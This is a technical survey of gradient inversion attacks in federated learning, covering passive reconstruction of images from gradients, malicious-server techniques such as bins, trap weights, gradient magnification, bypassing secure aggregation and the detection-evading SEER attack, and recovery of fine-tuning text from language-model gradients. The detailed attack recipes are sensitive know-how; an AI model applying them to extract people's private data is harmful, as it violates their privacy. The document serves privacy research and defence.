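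Other attacks use a generative model as the prior. This is a network trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers $z$. The attacker searches over $z$ instead of pixels, which makes the search much smaller. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) used this approach against clients that altered their gradients before sending them. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that generative models, more recently including diffusion models, have further improved the quality and scale of reconstruction.

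However, an attack can produce a realistic image without recovering it from the gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the 2022 attack still produced plausible ImageNet pictures, as long as it had the right labels. The label and the generator had supplied most of the content. On CIFAR-100, whose images differ from those the generator was trained on, the results didn't even show the right kind of object.

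Guo and colleagues tested two other uses of generators. Adjusting the generator's weights allowed closer pixel-level matches, but only if the client's model used the sigmoid activation function, which is now rare. Training a network to convert gradients directly into images required an auxiliary dataset similar to the client's.

### Du and colleagues' tests of realistic training

Most of these attacks assume that the client computes one gradient and sends it unaltered. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined more realistic client training and concluded that gradient inversion poses only "limited threats" to practical systems.

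Their first experiment varied the number of local updates. A client trained on four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images, using all of them in every update. The server treated the total change in the weights as a single gradient and tried to match it, either by adjusting pixels directly with a total-variation prior or by searching a generator's inputs. The table gives LPIPS scores, for which lower means a closer match:

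| Local updates | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues consider a reconstructed image unrecognisable if its score is above 0.1. By that standard, every attack had failed by the fourth update. This kind of attack does not account for the intermediate weights, which the server never sees.

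A further experiment split the client's data into small batches, as FedAvg does. With ten batches of CIFAR-10 images, the pixel attack scored about 0.14 whether or not the server knew the batch size. The number of images increased from 4 to 40 along with the number of steps, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

With a single update, the attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than 30 small images. They worked less well beyond those sizes, although generators helped with larger images. The reconstructions also often lost fine detail. Reconstructed photographs of clocks showed the outline but not the correct time, and numbers and text were unreadable. In many private pictures, such as photographs of documents, those details are the sensitive part.

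An average score can hide how well an attack recovers the most vulnerable image in a batch. Du and colleagues also counted an image as leaked if its LPIPS was below 0.1 and its PSNR above 18 decibels. In batches of 20 CIFAR-10 images, the pixel attack leaked only 4% of images by this measure, but with ten random starts it had a 47.5% chance of recovering the most vulnerable image in a batch. At a batch size of 50, both figures were zero for the pixel attack, while the generator attack still had a 7.5% chance of recovering the most vulnerable image. The results for batches of 20 fit poorly with Du and colleagues' defence of averages, which is that images in a batch usually leak to a similar degree.

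### When several answers fit the same gradient

A gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the attacker one equation. Each pixel value is an unknown. If there are fewer weights than pixel values, the equations can't determine the images. Du and colleagues state this as a theorem. For a model with $p$ weights and a batch of $B$ images with $D$ values each, if

$$p < B \times D$$

then there is some change $\Delta$ to the images that leaves the gradient the same. Their proof uses a linear approximation: near the true images, a small change in the pixels changes the gradient by a matrix with $p$ rows and $B \times D$ columns. A matrix with more columns than rows always sends some non-zero change to zero. Even a perfect search therefore couldn't tell the original from the altered version, and only a prior could favour one of them.

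In an example adapted from Fan and colleagues, a model has one weight and the gradient for a record $x$ is $2x$. The batches {3, −1} and {0, 2} both give a total gradient of 4. The server has one equation for two unknowns, so it can't tell which batch the client used.

This limit doesn't explain most of the failures that Du and colleagues observed. Their main test network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. A batch of 100 CIFAR images has about 307,000 pixel values, and one colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 786,000, so the equations outnumbered the unknowns by more than ten to one in both cases. The limit would matter for a batch of about 80 photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Du and colleagues say, however, that the practical limit is much lower than the theoretical one, because many gradient entries carry little information and attackers have limited computing power.

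Fan and colleagues argue instead that the right answer is usually unique but the search fails to reach it. To test this, they ran *iDLG* on single images with a small fully connected network. The search stalled at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. When they shifted pixels in the true images by as much as 16 grey levels, the distance stayed below 0.1. Even these visibly damaged copies matched the gradient better than the noisy reconstructions did, so the reconstructions were not alternative solutions.

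Fan and colleagues' attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. It matches only the largest gradient entries, and it checks the slope slightly ahead of the current guess to avoid overshooting. They report high-fidelity reconstructions in tests that included batches of up to 64, up to 12 local steps, medical images and models late in training. Their uniqueness theorem covers networks that begin with fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, they rely on an analogy and on having many more equations than unknowns.

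### Trained models and network design

Du and colleagues also used Geiping's method to attack nine image models over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction worked mainly in the early rounds. For VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15, which means a typical error of more than 80 grey levels per pixel. They link this to how abruptly the gradient changes when an image changes slightly. It changes smoothly in a new model, so small steps lead towards the original image, but more abruptly in a trained model, so the search gets stuck more easily.

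Guo and colleagues add that a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes the images harder to tell apart. Images with the same label cause the same difficulty. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, PSNR fell from 22.0 decibels when all labels differed to 14.0 when all were the same.

Some design features that make networks easier to train also make them easier to attack. A skip connection carries a layer's input past that layer and joins it to the output, which gives the error signal a shorter route back to the early layers. Du and colleagues found that removing any one skip connection from ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 made reconstruction much worse, especially if the connection was near the input. Blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side also helped the attack. The first such block in GoogleNet has only 2.3% of the weights, but matching its gradient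 alone gave a better LPIPS score than matching the whole gradient (0.088 against 0.205). Matching the whole gradient was evidently too hard for the search, so sending less of a gradient doesn't necessarily protect the client.

Even small design choices affected how well the attack worked. In a simple convolutional network, removing ReLU improved the attack's score from 0.0044 to 0.0011 (lower is better), while shrinking the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to a single pixel worsened it to 0.15. ReLU hinders gradient matching because its zeros discard information, but it helps the exact attacks, which use those zeros to separate records.

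Guo and colleagues found that larger networks resisted reconstruction better. A single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from ResNet-18. This is compatible with the result on skip connections, because Du and colleagues removed connections within one network, while Guo and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. But a general rule such as "complex models leak more" would be wrong.

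### Rounding, trimming and noise

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which also removes information that an attacker could use. Du and colleagues tested four kinds of processing with 100 clients: quantisation, which rounds each gradient entry to one of a few values; sparsification, which keeps only the largest entries; clipping, which caps large values; and perturbation, which adds random noise.

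Quantisation offered the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Rounding to 2 bits stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks, even when it was strong enough to damage the model. The victim took one local step on a single batch of ten images, so the test was easy for the attacker apart from processing such as quantisation and clipping. But Du and colleagues counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, which is generous for a defence.

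They also tried ROG, an attack designed for altered gradients. On CIFAR-100, ROG scored below the 0.1 limit against clipping for both networks tested, ResNet-18 and the transformer Swin, and against sparsification for Swin (0.091). Against quantisation and noise, it scored above the limit in every case. The evidence therefore supports using strong quantisation or noise against these attacks, but not the broader claim that almost any processing is enough.

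### Support for the sceptical view, and its limits

Guo and colleagues also consider the performance of gradient matching unsatisfactory, though they call it the most practical attack because it needs no auxiliary data and no interference with training. In their FedAvg tests on CIFAR-100, a server that ignored the client's local steps reached at most 11.6 decibels. A server that knew the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and simulated the client's training, reached at most 15.2 decibels, which still means a typical error of about 44 grey levels.

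Guo and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values per image. The proof assumes that the objective has no local minima other than the global one. Real networks don't satisfy this assumption, and they blame such local minima for failures on larger models. The theorem fits the observed trend but can't be used to determine when an attack on a real network must fail.

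Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and grouped them by what the attacker knows and can do. They report that matching attacks are not guaranteed to succeed and are highly sensitive to the experimental setup. The most vulnerable case they identify is FedSGD with a ResNet and small batches. However, they warn that ordinary image-similarity scores often underestimate the privacy risk of approximate reconstructions. For example, shifting a face by a few pixels would lower its PSNR considerably, but the face can remain recognisable.

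### Newer attacks on FedAvg

Du and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues in their FedAvg tests, used matching methods designed for a single gradient. Other attacks try to account for the client's hidden training path. If the client moves from $w_0$ to $w_T$ in $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the server can compute the average gradient along the way:

$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell(w_\tau)$$

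SME, a 2023 attack, searches the straight line between $w_0$ and $w_T$ for one point whose gradient can be used in place of the average. *NL-SME* (2025) replaces the line with a curve and adjusts the curve's shape during the attack.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, average the gradients at seven points along such a curve. A single point can't generally represent the whole path. In a test with one client and 100 local steps, they gave a hypothetical attacker the true images and every intermediate model. The best single point had a mismatch of 0.024 with the average gradient, and using two points on a fitted curve reduced it to 0.008.

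Their attack, PI-SME, recovered CIFAR-100 images after far more local steps than Du and colleagues tested:

| Attack | PSNR after 100 steps | PSNR after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping's method (2020) | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| DGGI, with a diffusion prior (2025) | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| SME (2023) | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| NL-SME (2025) | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| PI-SME (2026) | 26.5 | 23.2 |

At 26.5 decibels, the typical error is about 12 grey levels, so the rebuilt images closely resemble the originals. Taking many local steps is therefore not a dependable defence. Du and colleagues didn't test SME, although it was available before they published their conclusion.

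The attacker still had one advantage, because the client's model was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. All three path-based attacks performed much worse when the client's images came from 10 classes instead of 100, and real clients may hold data from only a few classes.

The server also can't easily tell whether the attack has worked. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya ran NL-SME for longer on the 250-step task, its reported mismatch kept falling, but PSNR dropped from 20.2 to 19.3 decibels. The method lets the attacker rescale gradient entries, and the extra iterations improved the rescaling rather than the images. A real attacker has no original images to compare with, so it would see only the falling mismatch.

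### Newer attacks on trained models

*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another source of failure, which is how a model's starting weights are drawn. Some common methods produce gradients with more zeros, and Geiping's attack performed worse as the number of zeros increased. The paper's own attack first matches the direction of the gradient, emphasizing the non-zero entries. It then matches the sizes of the entries, with a correction that keeps the largest from dominating.

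For one difficult but common choice of starting weights, the attack recovered single CIFAR-10 images at 47.7 decibels, an error of about one grey level, compared with 25.5 decibels for the best earlier attack. On 224-by-224-pixel medical images, it reached 21.2 decibels, compared with 14.2 for the best earlier method, and the edges of lesions were clearly visible.

The advantage continued into later training on small images. Across five stages, from an untrained CIFAR-10 model to one with 95% accuracy, the new attack averaged 33.0 decibels, compared with 28.3 for the best older attack, AGIC from 2022. Gradient inversion of single small images therefore isn't limited to early training. On larger photographs of faces, the new attack averaged only 14.4 decibels, although Zhu and colleagues report that facial details survived and that small shifts in position accounted for some of the error.

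Their results for longer local training are closer to the sceptical view. With one face image and one local step, PSNR was 21.6 decibels. A second step reduced it to 15.0, even with a very small learning rate, and the attack was then no better than the strongest older method. The advantage also disappeared with batches of 16 or more images.

Zhu and colleagues also tested FedLeak and got 14.0 decibels on single CIFAR-10 images and 11.1 on faces, much weaker results than its developers describe. This suggests that FedLeak's success depends on conditions that not every system will meet, though it isn't a failed replication, because the experimental setup was different.

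### What the verdict of "limited threats" covers

The strongest results on either side come from different attacks, networks and training procedures:

| Study | Attack | Network | Local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Pixel or generator search for a single gradient | Mainly ResNet-18 | 1 to 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two-stage matching | Mainly ResNet-18, untrained and trained | 1 to 3 |
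| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | Matching along a path | Small convolutional network | 100 and 250 |
| *Cascading Gradient Inversion* | Exact peeling | Network that begins with a fully connected layer | 1 |

Du and colleagues studied matching attacks, and their caution is well supported for deep convolutional networks, large images and several local steps. They are wrong to state that a passive server using exact methods can recover only a single image, and only from shallow models. *SPEAR*, which they list in their catalogue of attacks, had already recovered whole batches. The peeling attack of 2026 goes further for some networks, but it provides little evidence about a trained ResNet under FedAvg.

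LPIPS scores evidently aren't comparable across these experiments. PI-SME's reconstructions after 100 steps had a PSNR of 26.5 decibels, but Du and colleagues would call them unrecognisable because their LPIPS was 0.149, above the limit of 0.1. Guo and colleagues report a lower, supposedly better LPIPS of 0.114 for reconstructions with a PSNR of only 15.2 decibels. The 0.1 limit therefore can't serve as a general test of whether a picture has leaked. Du and colleagues' extra check on individual images uses the same limit, so it can't validate that limit independently.

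Large batches, large images and many local steps should make passive matching harder, but none of them guarantees protection. The path-based attacks show that a defence can weaken quickly when the attacker models the training procedure better. An active server has further options. *No More Guessing* tested its malicious-server attack under FedAvg on census income records, with 1,024 records at one client. After 30 attack rounds, it had recovered at least a quarter of the records exactly in every setting, and more than half in most.

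## What can a server learn by altering the model it sends?

A malicious server can recover exact records from batches of hundreds or even thousands, sizes that defeat most passive attacks. A large batch protects a record by adding its gradient to many others. But the server chooses the model's weights, and these determine which records activate each neuron and how much each record adds to the sum. It can choose weights that keep some records' gradients from mixing with others, or that shrink every contribution but one to almost nothing. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) points out that federated learning and secure aggregation still run as designed in most of these attacks.

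### Sorting records into bins

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, inserted a fully connected layer in front of an image classifier. Every neuron in this layer has the same weights, so all of them measure the same property of an image, such as its average brightness. Only the biases differ, and they act as thresholds: neuron $i$ fires for every image brighter than $c_i$. Two neighbouring neurons therefore fire for the same images, except those whose brightness lies between the two thresholds. The server subtracts one neuron's gradients from the other's and then takes the usual ratio of weight gradient to bias gradient:

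$$x = \frac{\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L} - \nabla_{w_{i+1}}\mathcal{L}}{\nabla_{b_i}\mathcal{L} - \nabla_{b_{i+1}}\mathcal{L}}$$

If exactly one image falls into the bin between the thresholds, $x$ is that image. Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the thresholds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron's gradient mixes all three images, the second's mixes the two brighter ones, and the third's contains only the brightest. The server can recover the other two by subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons. The shared images cancel only if each contributes equally to both gradients, which the server can arrange by giving all these neurons the same outgoing weights.

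The server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies among the clients' images, so that it can make the bins equally likely. A small set of similar images is enough. If $n$ records fall independently into $k$ such bins, each has a bin to itself with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

The server can compensate for a larger batch by adding proportionally more neurons. With 64 images and 128 bins, the probability that a given image is alone in its bin is about 61%. When Fowl and colleagues tested this case on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, they recovered most of the batch almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 75.8 decibels.

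A server needs only two bins to recover a single image, one of them narrow enough to catch one image per batch on average. The chance that it catches exactly one is about 37%, however large the batch. Fowl and colleagues recovered a photograph of a minibus, including its licence plate, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs. This version increased the number of weights in the network by only about 1%.

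Local training steps shift the thresholds, which makes the subtraction less exact. A variant with a different activation function avoids the subtraction. In a test with 64 photographs split over eight local steps at a small learning rate, about 70% were still identifiable from the reconstructions.

### Making neurons fire rarely

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, looked for a less conspicuous way to isolate records. In each neuron of a fully connected layer, they made a random half of the weights negative and the other half positive, then scaled the positive ones down slightly. Pixel values are never negative in their setup, so the weighted sum is usually below zero and the neuron outputs zero. It activates only for the occasional image whose bright pixels coincide with the positive weights. Each neuron has its own random pattern of weights,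 so different neurons activate for different images.

With 1,000 neurons and batches of 100, these "trap weights" at least doubled the share of records that the server recovered exactly:

| Dataset | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 22% | 46% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25% | 65% |

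The scaling factor has to be precise. On ImageNet, a factor of 0.99 gave the 46% in the table, but 0.98 and 0.995 each gave about 5%. The server can find a good value by first sending ordinary weights and tuning the factor on the images that leak from them.

Trap weights also worked under FedAvg. For clients with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a fully connected network, recovery was 58% after one local epoch and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, the server must also set the early filters to pass images through unchanged, but local training disturbs those filters, and reconstructions became much worse after a few epochs. Averaging over many clients hinders the attack more. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. The convex-hull limit also applies to this attack because it relies on single neurons to isolate records.

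### Magnifying one record's gradient

Binning and trap weights both need a fully connected layer that receives the image more or less intact. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) avoid this requirement in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*. They change only the model's weights, mainly in the last layer, so that one target record produces a large gradient and the others produce very small ones. The batch's gradient is then nearly the same as the target's, so the server can run gradient matching as if the batch held a single image.

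The attack therefore works on ordinary convolutional networks and very large batches, but its reconstructions are only approximate. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 batches of 128 with a ResNet-18. At its strongest setting, it recovered an image with a PSNR above 19 decibels from 77% of batches. *ARES* reports an average PSNR of only about 12 decibels on a much smaller network. Boenisch and colleagues add that the attack needs many updates from the same client, which a phone in a large federation may never provide.

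### Getting past secure aggregation

The sum that secure aggregation reveals is much like the gradient of one very large batch, and binning works on such a batch. Ten clients with 100 records each are equivalent to one client with 1,000, as long as each takes a single training step. The server doesn't learn whose record it has recovered unless the record itself reveals this. Fowl and colleagues conclude that their attack reduces secure aggregation to "secure shuffling".

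A server can also single out one client by sending different models to different clients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese introduced this approach in 2022. The server sends the target a working model and everyone else a model whose gradients are zero. Strongly negative weights and biases can do this, for example, because they keep ReLU neurons silent for every record. The sum then contains only one update:

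$$u_{\text{target}} + 0 + 0 + \dots + 0 = u_{\text{target}}$$

The cryptography works correctly but doesn't guarantee that all clients received the same model. Once the server has the target's update, it can apply any attack designed for single updates. Boenisch and colleagues suggest sending the target a model with trap weights.

LOKI, which Zhao, Sharma and colleagues published in 2024, extends the idea from one client to many. The server inserts a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer with bins. Each client's copy of the convolutional layer passes images through only a few channels, and no two clients share a channel. If client A uses channels 1 to 3 and client B uses channels 4 to 6, their images affect different weights in the next layer, so their contributions stay separate when the updates are added together. The bins then separate the images within each client's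 contribution.

Another attack leaves the model alone. Lam and colleagues (2021) combined the sums from many rounds with records of how often each device took part. Shi and colleagues describe the problem as a matrix factorisation:

$$G_{\text{sums}} = P\, G_{\text{clients}}$$

Each row of $P$ uses ones and zeros to show which clients joined a round. The server can use participation records to narrow down the possible columns of $P$, and once it knows $P$, it can solve for the individual updates. This attack assumes that a client's update stays roughly constant between rounds, and Garov and colleagues think servers rarely have such records.

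In some systems, each client also adds a small share of random noise before secure aggregation, and the shares together are meant to protect the sum. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2023 attack by Boenisch's group reconstructed individual records from such a system with the help of sybils, which are fake clients under the server's control. If every client in the round except the victim is a sybil, the server can subtract the sybils' updates, and the sybils need not add any noise. This leaves the victim's update with only the victim's share of the noise. In a round of 100 clients with equal, independent shares, that noise has a tenth of the intended standard deviation. The attack requires the server to be able to enrol fake clients and choose who joins a round, which is more than control of the weights.

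### ARES: using the layers already there

*ARES* (2026) applies bins to a fully connected layer that the network already has, usually near the end. The bins there isolate an image's internal representation $h$, which the server must convert back into pixels. The attack treats the earlier layers as an approximately linear measurement of the image $x$, with weights $W$, biases $b$ and a scaling factor $\mu$:

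$$h \approx \mu(Wx + b)$$

There may be fewer measurements than pixels, so many images could fit. But natural images are compressible, which means that a short list of frequency coefficients $\alpha$ describes most of their content. If $\Psi$ is the matrix that turns coefficients into pixels, so that $x = \Psi\alpha$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \|\alpha\|_1 + \|h - \mu W\Psi\alpha - \mu b\|_2$$

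The first term favours lists with few non-zero coefficients, and the second keeps the image consistent with $h$. The server makes the problem easier by filling the first layer with random weights, which provide varied measurements, and by setting later convolutional filters to pass their input through unchanged.

On five image datasets, including skin lesions and tissue samples, the average PSNR was at least 67 decibels for batches of 64 and between 33 and 42 decibels for batches of 256. Fowl and colleagues' method, adapted to the same unmodified network, scored between 13 and 17 decibels. That method separated about as many images, but ReLU had erased roughly half of the values that reached the bins. An average in decibels can combine exact copies with failures, so the scores for batches of 256 don't mean every image was clear.

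The attack also worked with secure aggregation among ten clients when the server used LOKI's method of sending each client different filters. The average PSNR was 53.7 decibels with 320 images in total and 51.9 decibels with 640.

The claim that ARES needs no change of architecture holds for the networks tested, but these were small. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers and no pooling or strides to shrink the image before a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. Garov and colleagues argue that pooling and strides prevent realistic networks from passing images through intact, so the results don't show that the attack would work on a standard ResNet.

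### Recovering records with a certificate

If two records share a bin, the ratio gives a mixture of them, and the attacker may not notice, because a mixture of two rows from an income table can look like a third person's row. *No More Guessing* (2026), by Diana and colleagues, solves this problem with a test that certifies correct reconstructions. It targets networks that begin with a fully connected layer, which are common for tabular data.

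The server gives all first-layer neurons the same random weights and uses the biases to cut the data into parallel slices. It needs to know the range of each feature but not how the data are distributed. In each round it discards empty slices and divides the others further. Two parallel cuts can enclose a record in the middle of the batch, so the convex-hull limit doesn't apply.

To certify a slice, the server compares two rounds. A slice's gradient is a weighted sum of the records in it, and the server changes the last layer's weights between rounds so that the proportions change. For example, suppose a slice contains $x_1 = (3, 1, 2)$ and $x_2 = (1, 4, 0)$ and first yields $2x_1 + x_2 = (7, 6, 4)$. In the next round, the server cuts the slice in two:

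- If the cut separates the records, the new slices might yield $3x_1$ and $5x_2$. The old vector is a combination of these, namely two-thirds of the first plus one-fifth of the second.
- If both records stay in the same new slice, it yields $3x_1 + 5x_2 = (14, 23, 6)$. No multiple of this equals (7, 6, 4), so the server knows that it has to keep cutting.

When the records in a slice are linearly independent, as in this example, the test is correct with probability one. The server then recovers each record and its target value, such as the person's income.

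Diana and colleagues tried this on a client with 2,048 Californian census records and a network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The attack recovered every record after 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. Their earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when given the smallest gap between records. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, but had also produced about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't distinguish from the correct ones.

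These results assume that the client computes one full-batch gradient in every round. In the FedAvg tests, local steps moved the cuts, so the certificate was no longer reliable. With one local epoch and batches of 512, the attack accepted 182 false records along with 804 correct ones. The server also needs the same client to use the same data for about a dozen rounds, which is realistic for a hospital but not for a phone.

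### Would clients notice?

Du and colleagues, who were sceptical about passive attacks, think that attacks that alter the model are too conspicuous to be practical. Garov and colleagues argue that clients could detect all the malicious-server attacks of the two main kinds known in 2023, but they also built one that evades their checks.

Attacks that rely on a fully connected layer leave traces in the model. If the server inserts the layer at the front of an image classifier, the change is obvious. The server can instead make the convolutional layers pass images through unchanged, but this requires handcrafting about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18. A client could search for filters with only one non-zero entry, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

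Gradient magnification leaves a trace in the gradients. A client can compute the gradient of each of its own records and check whether one dominates. Garov and colleagues' measure, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR), does this for every layer $W$ and takes the highest value:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W}\; \frac{\max_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\|}{\sum_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\| - \max_i \|\nabla_W \ell_i\|}$$

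If four records have gradients of length 8, 2, 1 and 1 in some layer, the ratio is 8/(2 + 1 + 1) = 2. If all but one are zero, the ratio is infinite, as in Wen and colleagues' original attack. Weaker versions of the attack had lower ratios, but they rarely recovered an image without being conspicuous. A model from an honest server can also have a high ratio, for example when it has overfitted. The client should still skip the round, because its update would expose a record whatever the server intended.

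SEER, Garov and colleagues' own attack, hides the separation of records from the client. The server picks a secret property that usually only one image in a batch has, such as being the brightest. It then trains the shared model together with a secret decoder on images of its own. The decoder begins with a linear map $d$, which the server trains to send the gradients of all other images to nearly zero:

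$$d(g_1 + \dots + g_B) = d(g_1) + \dots + d(g_B) \approx d(g_{\text{target}})$$

A second part of the decoder turns the result into an image. The client sees an ordinary mixed gradient, because the server separates it only later, by applying $d$. No one sets the weights by hand, so the model has no obviously artificial filters.

Garov and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 batches of 128 images with a ResNet-18. They counted a batch as breached if the PSNR of the recovered image exceeded 19 decibels:

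| Attack | Batches breached | Breached without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnification, strongest setting | 77% | 4% |
| Gradient magnification, weaker setting | 63% | 8% |
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

In other tests, SEER recovered an image from 88% of CIFAR-10 batches of 512 and from 82% of ImageNet batches of 64. With secure aggregation among four or eight clients, its success rate was between 41% and 53%. A model and decoder trained on CIFAR-10 recovered skin-lesion images from 98% of batches, so the server doesn't need data like the client's. However, SEER recovers at most one image per batch, and preparing it on one graphics processor took up to 7 days for small images and 14 for ImageNet. The attack also disproportionately exposes people with unusual records, because those records are more likely to have the secret property.

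"Without detection" here means that SEER passed the checks Garov and colleagues had devised for earlier attacks. They saw no clear way to detect SEER, but they expected better methods might detect it.

The checks that Garov and colleagues suggest would probably catch some of the newer attacks. For convolutional networks, ARES uses filters with a single non-zero entry, which is the pattern they suggest looking for. *No More Guessing* gives every first-layer neuron identical weights, which is easy to spot, although its later layers can look realistic. Trap weights are harder to detect, and Boenisch and colleagues show that the weights' overall distribution is close to a random one on ImageNet. Yet under the published recipe, the weights of every neuron add up to a negative number. In a newly initialised model, about half the sums should be positive, so a simple test designed for this attack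 would detect it.

Clients can counter attacks that depend on sending them different models by comparing a short fingerprint of the model each received. This wouldn't expose SEER or ordinary bins, because both can work when every client receives the same model.

Ordinary clients may not run any such checks. *ARES* assumes that clients would generally reject or detect a changed architecture, and *No More Guessing* assumes that they wouldn't check new weights. Neither paper tests its assumption on a deployed system. A hospital could inspect each model before training it, but phone owners depend on the client software. If the company that runs the server also writes that software, a built-in check can stop an intruder on the server or a rogue employee, but not the company itself.

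## What leaks when clients fine-tune a large model together?

Clients that fine-tune a language model together can leak the text they train on, sometimes word for word. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that the server knows because it comes with the model. A reconstructed token can't be slightly wrong the way a pixel can. This makes gradient matching harder, because a search that moves in small steps can end at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. But it also lets the server try every token in the vocabulary and check which ones fit the gradient.

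The embedding layer can reveal the words in a client's batch without any search. It is a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the batch. Unless the model also uses this table to produce its output, only those rows have a non-zero gradient, so the server can tell which words occurred but not their order. Clients often freeze this layer during fine-tuning, but the newer attacks described below work without its gradient.

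### Early attacks on text

TAG (2021) applied gradient matching to language models. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting embeddings and rearranging words, and used a language model to favour fluent sentences. FILM (2022) recovered the words from the embedding gradient and put them in order with beam search, which extends several promising sentences at once.

All three got worse quickly as batches grew. In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) tested them on BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters, using short English sentences from the CoLA dataset. On a scale from 0 to 100, ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, fell from 78–84 for one sentence to 33–37 for a batch of eight. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, was below 6 for the same batch, so almost none of the word order survived.

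### DAGER: testing every token

Petrov and colleagues replaced most of this guesswork with an algebraic test in DAGER (2024). Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, set out how it works. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes token vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, a weight matrix $W_Q$ turns these vectors into "queries", which help determine how much attention each token pays to the others. If $Z$ holds the $T$ token vectors of a batch, one per row, with $d$ numbers each, then

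$$Q = ZW_Q, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors. *SPEAR* exploits the same structure for images but relies on ReLU's zeros to separate the records, whereas DAGER uses the vocabulary. If $T$ is smaller than $d$ and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has rank $T$, the columns of the gradient span the same space as the token vectors. The vector of a token from outside the batch is unlikely to lie in that space.

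Suppose each vector has three numbers and the batch contains the tokens (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every linear combination of the two, the third number is the sum of the first two. The token (1, 1, 0) doesn't fit this pattern and lies 1.15 units from the plane these combinations form, so the server can rule it out.

The attack on a whole batch runs as follows:

1. Compute the space spanned by the first block's query gradient.
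2. Measure each vocabulary token's distance from this space and keep those below a threshold. If the model adds position information to the embeddings, test each token at each position.
3. Combine the remaining tokens into candidate sentences, run them through the first block, and test the resulting vectors against the second block's gradient.

The last step is much easier for decoder models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, where a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The server can build a sentence one token at a time and drop it at the first wrong token. In encoder models such as BERT, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. Some models add position information too late for the first test to reveal it. For two sequences of 16 tokens in such an encoder, Kalikman and colleagues count about $10^{35}$ possible arrangements.

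DAGER also fails when a batch has too many tokens. With GPT-2, Meerza and colleagues measured a ROUGE-1 of 100 for 16 CoLA sentences, 24 for 128 CoLA sentences, and zero for 64 excerpts from film reviews. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, so 64 excerpts averaging 12 tokens are enough to fill the space. Every token in the vocabulary then passes the test.

### SOMP: separating long texts

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, use the distance from the gradient's space to rank candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. Their passive server works in three stages:

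1. It scores vocabulary tokens against separate slices of the query gradient, one for each "attention head", and keeps the best 960 to 3,200.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring those that fit the second block's gradient and read fluently.
3. It computes the gradient each candidate would produce and picks the one that aligns best with the observed gradient. It subtracts that sentence's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder.

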